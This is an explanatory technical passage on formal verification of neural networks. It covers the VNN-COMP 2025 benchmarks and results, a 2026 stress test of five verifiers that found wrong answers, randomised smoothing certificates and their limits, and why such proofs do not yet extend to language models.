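Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describe the two most recent rounds covered here. The table shows some of the problems from the 2025 round.

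| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The entire bounded state space |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | A box around rewordings of one sentence |
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Parts of the state space |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel value up to 1/255 higher or lower |
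| Generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges of distance and appearance |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | From changes in one pixel to changes in all |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, and the tools may not have solved every case. In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,493 cases and found a counterexample in 1,082. The vision transformers had only two or three layers, used a substitute for the usual layer normalisation, and classified about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

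The sentence task comes closest to a guarantee about language. One of its two networks detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input, so the proof doesn't cover the language model. The box contains the rewordings that the benchmark's designers generated, but a different rewording may fall outside it.

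The competition also included SobolBox, which uses sampling and local optimisation. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, a verdict labelled "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool's own description. Of its 1,494 answers in the main track, 55 were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. That count rose to 437 when the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. They allowed this tolerance because rounding made some counterexamples work on one machine but not on another. Rounding can also make a proof about exact arithmetic fail when the margin is tiny.

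### Stress tests of the verifiers

In most benchmarks, nobody knows the right answer to the hard cases, so a false proof can go unnoticed. In May 2026, Troxell and colleagues published 225 cases built to be robust, meaning that no change to the input within the region alters the network's answer. They gave five verifiers ten minutes per case.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly called non-robust | Undecided | Unsupported or error |
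|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances. Some occurred when the region extended 99.9% of the way to the decision boundary.

A false claim of robustness is more dangerous, and a separate test with non-robust cases revealed one. A verifier had to check for several kinds of violation, but one routine seemed to return only the last check's result. If an earlier check found a violation and the last one didn't, the verifier declared the network robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug. A verifier's guarantee therefore also depends on its code, which is a reason for Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goal of requiring proofs that other programs can check.

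The hardest cases were often those with a small margin. In one series with polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN proved five of five cases when a known boundary point lay 0.005 outside the region, four of five at 0.001 and one of five at 0.0001. All five verifiers proved all 50 cases with the shrinking blocks, where even the product of norms is enough for a proof.

The study has two weaknesses. It ran on CPUs, although the leading tools in the 2025 competition used GPUs. It also counts 22 cases with polynomial networks among its 225 "provably robust" cases because a numerical search from 50 random starting points found no boundary inside the region. That search is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it, although α,β-CROWN did prove that 16 of the 22 are robust.

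### Randomised smoothing

Verification gets harder as networks grow because the verifier has to follow every layer. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and changes how it answers. The new, smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each and returns the most common answer. If the leading answer has probability p under this noise, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a distance of

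r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The guarantee holds because the noise clouds around two nearby inputs overlap, which limits how much p can change as the input moves. The value of p falls fastest when a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement separates the leading answer from the others. In that worst case, the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original input, and p falls to one half when the input reaches it. For a boundary of any other shape or orientation, p stays at least as high. Ford and colleagues' distance estimate for the original classifier uses the same formula but requires a roughly flat boundary, while the guarantee for the vote does not.

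Smoothing also provides a global Lipschitz constant. The probability of any answer under the noise can't change faster than 0.4/σ per unit of distance, however steep the original function is. With σ = 0.5, the slope of the smoothed sigmoid is at most 0.8, while the original's reaches 250. At x = 3, the noisy input stays below 4 with probability 97.7%, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1, exactly the distance to the boundary.

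In practice, the tester has to estimate p. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is then about 3.8σ. If a million copies all get the same answer, it rises only to about 4.3σ. If only 60% of the copies get the most common answer, the radius is about 0.25σ. The confidence applies to each certificate separately, so among 10,000 certified inputs, up to about ten could have a radius that is too large.

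The certificate holds only for a system that uses the vote, so a developer who certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the original has no guarantee. By Sutton and colleagues' theorem, random noise can miss a nearby boundary almost every time, so the original classifier could have an adversarial perturbation close to x even if all 100,000 votes agree. Suppose it has a tiny pocket of wrong answers at a distance of 0.01 from x. The original classifier gets an input in the pocket wrong, but the vote gets it right because the noise carries nearly all the copies out of the pocket.

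The objection does identify a real drawback, since the original classifier has to recognise images under noise much larger than the changes being certified. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise is typically about 55σ long, roughly 15 times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. Covering a change of 1/255 in each of 150,528 pixel values requires a radius of 1.52. σ must then be at least 0.4 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, which is enough noise to hide much of the image. Voting also works better for a fixed set of answers than for free text, because a language model rarely writes the same long reply twice.

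### States that nobody has listed

A certificate for one photograph covers slight alterations of it. Another photograph of the same object usually differs from it by much more, so certifying 10,000 test images doesn't guarantee anything about the next one. One task in the 2025 competition covered camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

A system could instead compute a certificate for each input as it arrives and pass the input to a person if the certificate fails, which doesn't require the right answer. The check would catch high sensitivity around the inputs the system receives, but not errors that persist when the input changes slightly. Each check would take up to 100,000 evaluations or several minutes of verification.

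Describing inputs with fewer numbers can also let a proof cover more of them. For the generated road images, one network generates a scene from five numbers and a second estimates the distance to a vehicle in it. The verifier analyzes the two together, so the proof covers a range of whole scenes instead of small pixel changes, though only scenes that the first network can generate.

The controller task has the broadest guarantee because its region is the entire bounded state space. It includes forward invariance, which means that every state in a safe set leads to a state in the same set. Proving this for one step guarantees that a system starting in the set never leaves it. The proof needs a model of how the system moves, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

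These controllers have two to six state variables, and their designers can write the safe set as a formula. For language models, the available proofs are much narrower, such as Jones's interval proofs for single repeating loops. Extending the controller method to a model in conversation would require a formula for the internal states in which the model behaves safely, and nobody has one.
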